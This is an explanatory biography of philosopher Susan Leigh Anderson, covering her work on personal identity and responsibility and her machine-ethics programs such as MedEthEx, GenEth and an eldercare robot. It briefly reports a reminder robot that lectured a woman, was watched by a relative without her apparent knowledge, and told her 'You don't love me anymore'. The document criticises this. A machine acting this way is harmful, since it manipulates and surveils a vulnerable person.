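# Susan Leigh Anderson: philosopher and co-founder of machine ethics

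## Who is Susan Leigh Anderson, and what did she write before machine ethics?

Susan Leigh Anderson (1944–2022) was a philosopher at the University of Connecticut (UConn) and, with her husband, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, a founder of machine ethics. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically, and it is separate from the ethics of how people build and use them. It covers whether a nursing home robot should leave a resident alone when she refuses her pills or telephone her doctor, but not whether the home ought to replace its night staff with a robot in the first place. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published conversation with two interviewers, dates the start of the programme to the turn of the 21st century. She was then in her mid-fifties and had been publishing on quite different subjects for about 25 years.

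The couple's work draws on an idea from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In 1930 Ross proposed that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude, being just, doing good and not causing harm. These duties are prima facie, meaning that each one counts in every case it bears on, but a stronger one can outweigh it. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend and comes across a road accident on the way. On Ross's view, they have a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help, and should usually help. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is stronger. Anderson thought the theory needed a decision principle, a rule that says which action is right when prima facie duties conflict, and in UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* she blamed the lack of one for the theory's limited following. Ross would probably not have called this a gap, since he held that weighing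 the duties in a particular case was a matter for judgement.

Two more terms come from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. An explicit ethical agent is a machine that represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose its actions. An ordinary cash machine is not one, because it pays out the right money only as its designers built it to and does not represent honesty or harm. A full ethical agent, such as an adult human, has the qualities needed for moral responsibility, by which Moor meant consciousness, free will and the capacity for thoughts about things. The Andersons set out to build explicit ethical agents.

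### Training and career

Anderson earned her doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to Byford's (2017) podcast interview, *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*. She received it in 1974, according to PhilPeople's *Sarah Anderson*, a publication list that gets her first name wrong, and her dissertation was about multiple personality and its bearing on personal identity.

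She taught at UConn's Stamford campus, and by November 2010 she had retired and was professor emerita. A good deal of her work on machines therefore dates from her retirement, including *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011), which she edited with Michael Anderson, and "The Promise of Ethical Machines", a December 2016 article on her author page at Project Syndicate, which publishes opinion pieces. According to The Portobello Bookshop's author biography, she specialized in applied ethics, most recently biomedical ethics and machine ethics. She received funding from the National Endowment for the Humanities and, jointly with Michael Anderson, from NASA and the National Science Foundation.

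Anderson, who lived in New Milford, Connecticut, died on 30 July 2022, aged 77, as UConn Today's *UConn People* (2022) reported that August. Some author pages still describe her in the present tense. The philosophy department's memorial page, UConn's *In Memoriam*, lists her fields as the self, applied ethics, critical reasoning and logic, machine ethics, 19th-century philosophy, and philosophy in literature. Apart from machine ethics, this list describes what she published before 2005 fairly well.

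### How many persons does a body have?

Her dissertation dealt with multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder. A patient with this condition has two or more personalities, often with different manners and memories, that take turns controlling the same body. The traditional problem of personal identity is about identity over time, such as what makes a woman of sixty the same person as a certain girl of six. In *Coconsciousness and numerical identity of the person* (1976), Anderson argued that multiple personality also raises the problem of how to determine the number of persons in a body at a single moment.

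Split-brain patients raise the same question. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to relieve epilepsy, and in the laboratory one half can respond to things that the other is apparently unaware of. Anderson claimed that in both conditions the normally unified self is so divided that one has to ask whether there is still only one person. She thought philosophers lacked the concepts to discuss this, and she proposed a test for counting the persons associated with a body at a given moment. She thanked John Perry, a leading writer on personal identity, for suggestions at an early stage.

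Coconsciousness, the idea in her title, is roughly the relation between experiences that someone has together, as when a concert-goer hears the cello and sees the cellist. In ordinary people, all the experiences of a moment seem to be related in this way, so the number of persons present isn't in question. Writers on multiple personality have also used the word for a second personality that stays aware in the background while the first one acts. This possibility makes it hard to say how many persons a body has at a single moment. If two personalities strictly alternate, one going blank whenever the other takes over, there is only one stream of experience at a time, and one could say on that basis that the body has one person at each moment. (Whether Tuesday's person is also Monday's is the old problem of identity over time.) That reasoning doesn't apply if both personalities are aware at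 once.

Thomas Nagel had argued in 1971 that split-brain patients have no whole number of minds. The kind of counting test Anderson wanted can work only if he was wrong, or at least if persons can be counted even when minds cannot.

Two years later, in *The Substantive Center Theory Versus the Bundle Theory* (1978), she turned to what a self is. On the bundle theory, which goes back to David Hume, a self is only a collection of experiences that are related to one another in the right way. On a substantive center theory, there is also a core that has all of these experiences. In the paper's opening, which appears on PhilPeople, Anderson approaches the dispute through the then-recent literature. Philosophers had argued a great deal from imaginary cases, often brain transplants, in which the contents of one person's mind end up in another body. Most had concluded that being the same person requires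 mental continuity but not spatio-temporal continuity. Philosophers then became interested in split brains and multiple personalities, where a single body seems to have more than one mental stream, and they took this as good reason to think that more than one self was involved.

A bundle theorist moves almost automatically from two streams to two selves, because if a self just is a bundle, two separate bundles are two selves. Someone who believes in a substantive center can allow that one owner might have two disconnected sets of experiences, just as one landlord can own two houses with no door between them. But then it is very hard to say what evidence could show whether there was one owner or two.

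Anderson came back to the subject in 1980 with a three-page note on Roderick Chisholm, who had denied that a person is an *ens successivum*, his term for a thing that exists only as a succession of different things standing in for it, like a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one. He argued that if people were like that, then whenever someone hoped for rain, their current stand-in would do the hoping, and they would hope only through it. This seems false, because people hope for things themselves.

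Anderson spent years on what has to be true for a body to house a person. She later asked a similar question about a machine, when she considered whether the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" had moral standing, that is, whether its interests counted morally for their own sake. Her earlier work plausibly led to this question, though that is an inference from the subject matter.

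### Character and responsibility

By the 1990s Anderson had moved on to what a self must be like for anyone to be responsible for their actions. In *A Picture of The Self Which Supports Moral Responsibility* (1991) she assumed, without trying to prove it, that we can hold at least some people responsible for some of their actions, and asked what picture of the self is compatible with this. In particular, she asked whether we can hold people responsible for actions that follow inevitably from their characters.

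Suppose that an embezzler's theft followed inevitably from her character. One can argue, as Hume did, that blame is appropriate precisely when an act comes from the person's character, because an act with no source there would be more like a spasm. One can also argue that nobody chooses the character they start with, so blaming her for what hers inevitably produces is like blaming her for her height. Each argument is persuasive alone, but they seem to rest on different ideas of what the embezzler is. If she is her character, then she does whatever it does. If there is something more to her, which can stand back from her character and resist it, then it matters whether she could have resisted. The 1978 paper presents a similar choice, between a self made up of traits and a self that has them.

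Her best-documented argument from this period is a reply to the philosopher Susan Wolf. In the article "Asymmetrical Freedom" and the book *Freedom Within Reason*, Wolf had tied responsibility to the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. This has the odd consequence that people who could not have acted otherwise can deserve credit for a good act but not blame for a bad one. A woman too decent to stand by while a child drowned deserves credit for helping, because she did the right thing for the right reasons and so clearly had the ability to. A man whose upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with cruelty lacks that ability, so he is not responsible for being cruel.

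Anderson replied in *Being Morally Responsible for an Action Versus Acting Responsibly or Irresponsibly* (1995). She argued that Wolf had given what Anderson called, in her abstract on PhilPeople, "a nice analysis" of acting responsibly or irresponsibly, but had mistaken it for an account of when people are morally responsible for what they do. Anderson thought others shared this confusion, and that Wolf was a particularly good example of where it leads.

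A drunk driver acts irresponsibly but is still responsible for driving drunk. Saying that someone acted responsibly praises how she acted, while saying that she is responsible for an action means only that she must answer for it, good or bad. Given this distinction, Wolf's asymmetry looks much less surprising. Acting responsibly involves a grasp of good reasons, so it favours people who get things right, but this doesn't settle who is answerable for getting things wrong.

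Defenders of Wolf can fairly reply that she was writing about when people deserve praise and blame, which is what most philosophers mean by being responsible for an act, and not offering a theory of conscientious behaviour. If it is unfair to blame a man for failing to act on reasons he could not grasp, a distinction between two phrases does not make it fair. Anderson's distinction seems sound, but it settles the matter only if being answerable for an act does not depend on what the agent could understand. Anderson continued to write about the subject in *Problems in developing a practical theory of moral responsibility* (1996).

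The distinction between acting well and being answerable looks like the part of her early work most useful for machine ethics. If the two are separate, a machine might choose the right action on the right grounds without anyone first having to decide whether it is morally responsible. Moor draws a similar line between explicit and full ethical agents. The link between this distinction and machine ethics is also an inference, though a modest one.

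### Abortion, frozen embryos and sex-stereotyping

Anderson's work in applied ethics begins with two articles in the journal *Public Affairs Quarterly*: *Criticisms of Liberal/Feminist Views on Abortion* (1987) and *The Status of Frozen Embryos* (1990). The two topics are related. Defenders of abortion have usually argued either that the fetus is not yet a person with a right to life or that, even if it is, a woman does not owe it the use of her body. The second argument does not apply to a frozen embryo, which is in nobody's body, so the remaining question is what an embryo is and what people owe it. A Tennessee judge faced that question in a 1989 divorce case, *Davis v. Davis*. The judge treated the couple's seven frozen embryos as children and gave the wife custody of them, but higher courts later overturned the ruling.

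*Equal Opportunity, Freedom and Sex-Stereotyping* (1991), a reply to the philosopher Michael Levin, shows more of her views. In *Feminism and Freedom*, Levin had argued that innate differences between the sexes go beyond anatomy and make sex-stereotyping both inevitable and legitimate. He added that stereotyping is compatible with men and women acting freely and having equal opportunity, in the job market and elsewhere. Anderson attacked both claims but concentrated on the second.

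Anderson argued that Levin's position sounds plausible only because he defined "freedom" and "equal opportunity" so minimally. Suppose, for instance, that a woman is free to take a job as long as nobody forces her out of it, and has an equal opportunity as long as no rule bars her. Then a girl who has heard from every adult since infancy that engineering is for boys is still free to become an engineer, and has the same opportunity as her brother. Under definitions like these, stereotyping could hardly ever limit freedom.

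Anderson said this mistake leads Levin into a false dilemma, in her description a choice between two options. One is a libertarian ideal with freedom and equal opportunity, but also sex-stereotyping and a patriarchal society, which people cannot end by voluntary means. The other is a feminism that denies the legitimacy of stereotyping, treats any unequal outcome as proof of unequal opportunity, and therefore supports quotas, which greatly reduce freedom. If freedom and opportunity mean more than Levin allowed, one can object to stereotyping for the sake of freedom itself, without having to accept quotas or see every unequal outcome as an injustice.

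This solution is reasonable but incomplete. Upbringing shapes everyone's wishes to some extent, and anyone who wants more than Levin's minimal freedom has to say how much shaping is too much. Anderson is also hard to place in a camp, because she had criticised feminist views on abortion four years earlier. She also wrote on evil in 1990 and on natural rights in 1995, but her lasting interest was biomedical ethics, which is probably why she turned to medical dilemmas when she later needed cases for a machine.

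### Short books for students

Anderson also took an interest in how philosophers teach. Between 1979 and 1988 she wrote at least six reviews for the journal *Teaching Philosophy*, several of them of handbooks and introductory texts. She then wrote three introductions for the Wadsworth Philosophers Series. The publisher planned about 100 of these short books, each on a single thinker, to help students follow a course and take part in discussion.

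*On Kierkegaard* (2000) is an 83-page book on the Danish religious thinker. Anderson told the story of Kierkegaard's life, explained what he was reacting against and the main themes of his philosophy, and ended by discussing its importance and some concerns about it. *On Dostoevsky* (2001), at 84 pages, is slightly unusual in a series on philosophers because Dostoevsky was a novelist, but it suits Anderson, whose fields included philosophy in literature.

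The third book is *On Mill* (2000), 90 pages on John Stuart Mill. She wrote about Mill over a longer period than the other two philosophers, contributing the chapter "Mill's Life" to *The Blackwell Guide to Mill's Utilitarianism* (2006) when she was already working on machine ethics. Mill is also the only one of the three with an obvious bearing on that work. Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, which makes it the major ethical theory that most resembles a calculation.

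## How did she and Michael Anderson start machine ethics?

Two journalists have described how the collaboration began, but they disagree about who brought the problem to whom. As Michael Anderson tells it in Graham's *Personal robots are coming into your home* (2018), he had just finished ten years of research on how computers might handle information in diagrams, and he wanted a new project. He had long been fascinated by HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A book about the making of the film made him think it was time to take the ethics of AI systems seriously, and having "a live-in ethicist" gave him the confidence to try. Susan Anderson was sceptical at first, "in true philosopher fashion".

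Keats's account in *Designing a Moral Machine* begins instead with Anderson, who was puzzling over whether competing moral obligations could be ranked. She asked her husband because he knew about algorithms. He happened to be reading about the film at the time, and it struck him that the year was 2001 and that capabilities like HAL's were close.

Both stories could be partly true. Ross left open the question of how to rank duties, and a philosopher is more likely than a computer scientist to have raised it. But the couple's first program was utilitarian, and utilitarianism has only one duty, so there was nothing to rank. According to Graham, they turned to Ross only later, when they realised that his theory suited the task better. This order of events slightly favours Michael's version. Neither journalist quotes Susan Anderson on how the work started.

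Michael wrote the learning algorithms, which derive a general principle from examples that ethicists supply, and Anderson brought the ethical theory. In the introduction to *Machine Ethics*, the collection they edited in 2011, the couple wrote that ethicists in such a partnership must be precise, because a program can't contain vagueness. They added that AI researchers must accept that ethics is a long-studied discipline and defer to ethicists about what counts as acceptable behaviour.

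Anderson told Graham that her overall goal for the project was to improve ethical theory, ideally to the point where all rational people could accept it. Three years later, in the conversation with Anderson and colleagues, she ranked this goal second and said the main purpose was to make sure autonomous systems behave ethically towards people.

### Three claims to establish

When the couple began, Michael recalled in the same conversation, most people thought of ethical machines as science fiction and expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future. The Andersons therefore kept to immediate, practical problems, and tried to give evidence for three claims:

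1. An autonomous system need not be fully developed before its behaviour raises ethical concerns.
2. Ethics can be represented in a computer and computed.
3. Ethical principles can guide the behaviour of an autonomous system.

The claim about undeveloped systems is the easiest to support. In their introduction, Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a robot that did little more than set and give reminders. It asked a woman whether she had taken her medication, had her show it the empty pillbox, and lectured her about the medication's importance. A relative was watching over the internet, and nothing in the video suggested that she knew. Later the robot reminded her that her favourite programme was starting, but she had guests and told it to go away. It replied, "You don't love me anymore," which delighted the guests. The Andersons objected to the paternalism, the apparent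 spying, and the pretence that a machine could have a loving relationship with a vulnerable person, all of which can arise with a simple robot.

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for machine ethics, because the faults are in the design and a designer can delete the line about love without giving the robot any principles. The Andersons answered that this works only for simple machines, such as a cash machine, whose designers can anticipate everything it might do and build in safeguards. Nobody can foresee every situation that a robot will face when it looks after old people all day, so it needs some way of weighing ethical considerations for itself. This is a reasonable answer, but it supports giving ethical principles to future robots rather than to the one in the video.

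The Andersons at first based their claim that ethics is computable on utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham had treated as a kind of arithmetic with pleasures and displeasures. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they conceded that most ethicists think the theory is incomplete, since it has trouble with justice and can require sacrificing one person for the majority. They said it still shows that a plausible ethical theory is computable in principle. It does, but people who doubt that ethics is computable are mostly thinking of the considerations that Bentham's sum omits. To persuade them, the Andersons had to show that a machine could also handle several conflicting duties, which is much harder.

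The remaining claim, that principles can guide what a machine does, needed a working machine. They didn't have one until 2010.

### From a workshop paper to a book

The first publication was "Towards Machine Ethics", a seven-page paper by the Andersons and Chris Armen, their co-author on several early papers. It proposed programming ethical principles into robots. They presented it in San Jose in 2004 at a workshop of the AAAI, the main American society for AI research. The workshop was about how groups of software agents organise themselves, so probably few people attended because of an interest in ethics.

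A year later, in 2005, the Andersons co-chaired the AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics and edited its papers with Armen. The couple wrote in their report on it, *The status of machine ethics* (2007), that it brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was and to compare ways of building an ethical machine. They and Armen presented a paper on implementing two ethical theories. In her own paper, *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Anderson recommended starting with a program that advises people. Such a program, unlike an autonomous ethical machine, doesn't require anyone to decide what ethical status the machine itself has. The philosopher Steve Torrance, who also took part in the symposium, was less optimistic than the couple. He argued that only organic beings are genuinely sentient, and that a machine could therefore never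 be a full ethical agent.

In 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. It is probably the most useful thing the early field produced, mainly because of Moor's article, which set out the distinction between explicit and full ethical agents that the Andersons used from then on. The issue also contained "An Approach to Computing Ethics", in which they and Armen described a program for medical dilemmas. Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit contributed "Why Machine Ethics?". That year Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, proposed the rival method of training neural networks on past cases until they could classify new ones.

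The couple then put their case to AI researchers in general, in an invited article for the AAAI's *AI Magazine* in 2007. They gave three reasons for the work. Self-driving cars and armed robots could hurt people, the public might refuse to accept autonomous machines without ethical safeguards, and trying to program ethics might expose flaws in ethical theories. They also replied to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued in 2000 that people should give up dangerous technologies. The Andersons thought machine ethics was a more realistic solution, partly because society might be unable to stop everyone from building such machines.

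This article also links Anderson's earlier philosophy to her work on machines. Some critics say that machines cannot behave ethically because they lack consciousness and free will. The Andersons answered that an agent may need these to be morally responsible for an action, but not to do the right thing and justify it by a principle. For this distinction, they cited Anderson's 1995 paper replying to Susan Wolf.

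"Robot Be Good" appeared in *Scientific American* in October 2010 and brought the work to general readers. It opens with two residents of a care home who both want the television remote, and a robot that gives it to one of them because the other saw her favourite show the day before. The scene was imaginary, but the Andersons had programmed a real robot, a small humanoid called Nao made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to use an ethical principle in deciding when to remind a patient about medication and when to notify a doctor. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier robot had relied on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

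The Cambridge University Press collection, *Machine Ethics*, followed in 2011. It has 31 chapters in five parts. Three chapters cover the nature of the field and two cover its importance. Eight, including ones by Drew McDermott, Deborah Johnson and Luciano Floridi, raise problems for the field. The longest part has 14 chapters on ways of building an ethical machine, ranging from logic programming and neural networks to utilitarianism and Kant. The last four chapters are about the field's future.

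Anderson wrote more of the book than anyone else. Four chapters are hers alone:

- "Machine Metaethics", on what the field should aim for
- "Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics"
- "The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a Basis for Machine Ethics"
- a chapter in the last part, on how machines might advance ethical theory and encourage people to behave better

She wrote a fifth chapter with Michael, on how a machine could learn duties and principles through a dialogue with ethicists. He has no chapter of his own. The editors also included people who disagreed with them. In her opening chapter, Anderson says the ultimate goal is a machine that does its own ethical reasoning. The editors' introduction names three contributors, Bruce McLaren, Helen Seville and Debora Field, who reject that goal because they are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions.

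### Is "co-founder" the right word?

The Andersons did not coin the term "machine ethics", and they didn't claim to. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used it in 1987, 17 years before their workshop paper, when he suggested that people might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". His article appeared in *AI Magazine*, which later published one by the Andersons. *Robot Be Good* has a timeline of the field that mistakenly dates the expression to 2000 and credits it to J. Storrs Hall, a writer on future technology whose essay *Ethics for Machines* appeared that year. The timeline also says John Stuart Mill proposed in the 1780s that ethics is computable, some twenty years before he was born. Anderson had written a book on Mill, so that error may be the magazine's. The notes to Byford's 2017 podcast describe the couple as "almost coining" the term, which is about right.

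The idea is also older than their work. James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, presented "Towards the Ethical Robot" at a workshop in Florida in May 1991. He asked how free-ranging robots ought to behave and what their top-level instructions should look like, and compared several approaches. Roger Clarke published a critique of Asimov's laws as a basis for real robots in 1993 and 1994. In 2000 Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", which proposed a moral version of the Turing test that a machine would pass if people questioning it about morality could not tell it from a human. McLaren had also written programs that compared ethical cases before 2004, so the Andersons weren't quite the first to put ethical reasoning into software.

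Others were working on machine ethics at the same time. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* came out in 2008, well before the Cambridge collection, and its publisher advertised it as the first book on building artificial moral agents. In Byford's *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (2024), Wallach calls himself one of the earliest people in machine ethics and estimates that perhaps a hundred people in the world cared about these issues at the time. The two pairs seem to have got on well. *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), a post on a blog with the same name as the book, congratulated "our colleagues" on the *Scientific American* article when it appeared.

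The Andersons can claim some more specific firsts. They organised the 2005 symposium, which UConn Today called the first international conference on machine ethics. It was devoted entirely to that subject, whereas Gips had spoken at a workshop on human and machine cognition in general. They also seem to have originated the method of having a machine learn from cases how to weigh Ross's duties. As far as anyone has shown, the first robot to act on a principle obtained this way was also theirs. They share credit for the idea of an ethical machine with Gips, Hall and Allen's group, and for making it an academic subject with Wallach and Allen.

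Anderson can therefore fairly be called a "co-founder" in the sense that she helped turn a scattered topic into a field, though she was not the first to think of it. In a field of about a hundred people, a symposium, a special issue and a large collection were a large part of founding it. The Andersons included essays by their predecessors Gips, Clarke and Hall in the 2011 book, but they were less careful to credit Armen. He co-wrote the 2004 paper and co-edited the symposium papers, but the *Scientific American* timeline lists the paper under the Andersons' names alone, and most later accounts of how the field began leave him out.

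## What did she contribute to the programs and robots they built?

Anderson supplied the ethics for these systems by choosing a theory, breaking dilemmas down into duties, and helping to decide which answers counted as right.

She brought to the work the problem that Ross's theory has no principle for deciding what to do when duties conflict. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted a theory to be consistent, complete and practical, and to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argued that Ross's theory could fail on all four counts. It would be inconsistent, for example, if one duty made an action right and another made the same action wrong. They added that leaving such conflicts to intuition lets people rationalise whatever they already wanted to do.

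The charge of inconsistency seems unfair. A prima facie duty is a consideration to be weighed, and two such duties can favor different actions without contradicting each other, just as a flat can be cheap but too far from work. But Ross offers little guidance on how to decide between conflicting duties, and this is a bigger problem for a machine, which has no intuitions to consult. The Andersons therefore collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a program learn the missing principle from them.

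### Jeremy and W.D.

Their first program, Jeremy, applied Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the results for everyone, and picked the action with the highest total. For example, a student wants to play loud music at night and is very likely to enjoy it very much, which adds 1.6. Two neighbours are somewhat likely to find it somewhat unpleasant, which subtracts 0.5 each. The total is 0.6, so Jeremy would pick the music over silence, which scores 0. With four such neighbours the total would be −0.4, and Jeremy would pick silence.

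Anderson and her colleagues objected to utilitarianism itself, but they thought an ideal program of this kind might follow it better than people do, because it would calculate exactly, favour nobody and consider every option.

The next program, W.D., used Ross's duties instead. The user scored how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and W.D. chose the action with the highest weighted total, according to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020). A weighted total gives each duty a fixed strength, so a point of one duty is always worth the same number of points of another. The cases in their next project don't fit this pattern.

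### A patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx was a program that advised health workers on a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment they had recommended or try again to change the patient's mind. The team chose medicine partly because one of them, evidently Anderson, had a background in biomedical ethics, and partly because ethicists agree more there than in other applied fields.

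The dilemma involves three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm, which here includes preventing it), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. They come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. A patient's refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free enough of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

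Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Take a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and who will probably die without it. The scores are:

| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |

According to Anderson and colleagues, the right answer is to accept the patient's decision, because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body, even though trying again has the higher simple total, 3 to −2.

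The program works with the differences between the two actions. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and +3. The team trained MedEthEx on this case and three others. In the table below, a positive number means that the duty favours the right action:

| The patient refuses | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
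| a drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy, in denial about having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case produced four examples of wrong answers. The learning method, inductive logic programming, derives general logical rules from worked examples. Here it had to find a rule that fits all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The rule consists of alternative conditions, each of which sets a minimum for every difference, and an action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in any one condition. MedEthEx found four conditions:

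- autonomy at least +3
- nonmaleficence at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- nonmaleficence at least +1 and autonomy at least −2
- beneficence at least +3 and autonomy at least −2

If a condition omits a duty, that duty can have any value. In this dilemma, the differences in nonmaleficence and beneficence are always 0, 2 or 4 points, so "at least +1" means any harm and "at least +3" means a severe loss of benefit. The autonomy difference is 3 points if the refusal is fully autonomous and 2 if it isn't. Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

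Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two kinds of refusal make 18 possible cases. MedEthEx learned its rule from four of them, and the rule also covered the other 14. Under that rule, the health worker should accept the patient's refusal in 11 of the 18 cases, including all nine in which the refusal is fully autonomous, and try again to change the patient's mind in the other seven.

The training cases also show why a weighted total like W.D.'s won't work. In the antibiotic case, 3 points of autonomy must outweigh 4 of nonmaleficence and 4 of beneficence, so autonomy must weigh more than the other two duties combined. In the chemotherapy case, 2 points of each of the other duties must outweigh 2 of autonomy, so autonomy must weigh less than the two combined. No weights can satisfy both requirements, but this depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead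 of +2, suitable weights could fit all four cases.

### Did the program discover anything?

In the 2021 conversation, Anderson said the result supported Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. She said it also gave credence to reflective equilibrium, the American philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases to each other until they fit.

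Both claims seem too strong. The priority of harm was already in the training cases, where the health worker accepts a refusal that deprives the patient of a small benefit but challenges one that also does some harm. In Rawls's method, a good principle can be a reason to give up a judgement, whereas MedEthEx kept the judgements fixed and adjusted only the principle.

The team took the right answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from "our project's ethicist", whose views they said reflected a general consensus. An ethicist could easily have filled in all 18 answers by hand, so the program was useful mainly because it turned scattered judgements into a short rule that people can read and dispute.

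### Robots and pills

EthEl, from 2008, applied the same approach to monitoring whether patients take their medication. As Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, an overseer enters the time of the dose, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to reach its maximum. A human therefore doesn't have to make a new ethical judgement each time a patient refuses.

The Nao robot of 2010 did a similar job, but it had a body and could speak. In an example from AZoRobotics, a patient who refuses a painkiller faces little risk, so the robot leaves the patient alone. If the patient refuses a more important drug, the likely harm grows until notifying the doctor becomes more important than leaving the patient alone.

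This looks less respectful of autonomy than MedEthEx, whose principle has the health worker accept a fully autonomous refusal even if the patient will die. The difference is defensible because a small robot has no good way to tell whether a refusal is fully autonomous, while the doctor it calls may be able to find out.

### GenEth and the Ethical Turing Test

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties, but GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014) called a general ethical dilemma analyzer, builds its list as an ethicist enters cases. For each case, the ethicist names the ethically relevant features and says which of two actions is better. GenEth infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature, then looks for a principle that fits all the cases so far.

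If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to find a feature that separates the cases, use a finer scale, or admit that one of the answers was wrong. This is much closer to Rawls's method than MedEthEx was, because the ethicist can now revise a judgement.

One of their examples was a car that can take control from its driver. It should not take control when the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, but it should when the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no reason. From six such cases, GenEth produced a principle with five alternative conditions. Under one, an action is preferable if it better keeps the car in its lane, and under another, if it does more to prevent harm to people.

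These two can conflict, for example when the driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child and taking control would steer the car back towards the child. Taking control is better for lane-keeping, and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the principle makes each action preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything and expected more cases to refine the principle. GenEth would have to revise the principle if someone thought of the swerve case and entered it.

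To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised what they called an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on reminding patients about medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. A majority agreed with GenEth on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17.

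These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the principles fit by design. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, presumably Anderson, who agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. Without that ethicist, the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the ethicist who agreed least often did so on 75% of the questions. The most disputed questions were about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the same dilemma the team had chosen for MedEthEx because the ethics seemed clear. The Andersons replied that people were less likely to put an autonomous system in charge of such a sensitive decision.

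A test like this can show that many ethicists accept a principle's answers to the listed cases, but not that a machine would recognise those cases in a real setting or that the ethicists are right. The Andersons also suggested that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise the score. It probably would, but partly because the ethicists would no longer have to identify those features themselves. Still, the Andersons tested more than most researchers in the field. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that over half the work they surveyed had only an informal evaluation or none, and that the field had no benchmarks.

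### The eldercare robot

The couple built the last of these systems with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, using one principle to govern all of a robot's behaviour. The robot could charge itself, look for tasks, engage with the patient, remind, warn, or notify an overseer. In a worked example, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, scored these six actions on seven duties, and reminding ranked first. The duties included keeping commitments, respecting autonomy, and not leaving the patient immobile for too long.

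The robot compares its actions in pairs, ranks them, performs the best one, and repeats the process as the situation changes. If its battery runs low, charging rises in the ranking because the robot has a duty to stay ready. Michael explained in 2021 that this duty doesn't imply that the robot matters morally, since a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes work on a simulated robot and a real one.

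### Where the scores come from, and other limits

All these systems depend on numbers that people supply or tell the machine how to calculate. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) observed that ethical reasoning systems, including GenEth, either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or were given it ready-made. They also noticed that the eldercare robot treats "readiness", which depends mostly on battery charge, as the same kind of thing as "good".

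The Andersons had a partial answer for programs that give advice. MedEthEx was to ask the health worker ordinary questions and convert the replies into scores, using an ethicist's knowledge of the dilemma. This is sensible when a trained person is there to answer. But a robot alone with a patient has to judge whether he is asleep or unconscious, and the ethical principle doesn't help it do that.

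Another worry is that a machine may not notice it is in an ethical situation. Anderson told her interviewers in 2021 that it never has to, because whenever a machine deals with people, some of its possible actions are better than others, so all of them should fall under the principle, "no matter how trivial". The eldercare robot works this way. Her reply is a good one, but it moves the difficulty to the machine's perception, since the robot still has to notice the features that make one action better than another. The bioethicist Larry Churchill, in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), argues that an AI could reason about ethics very well and still fail to recognise an ethical issue.

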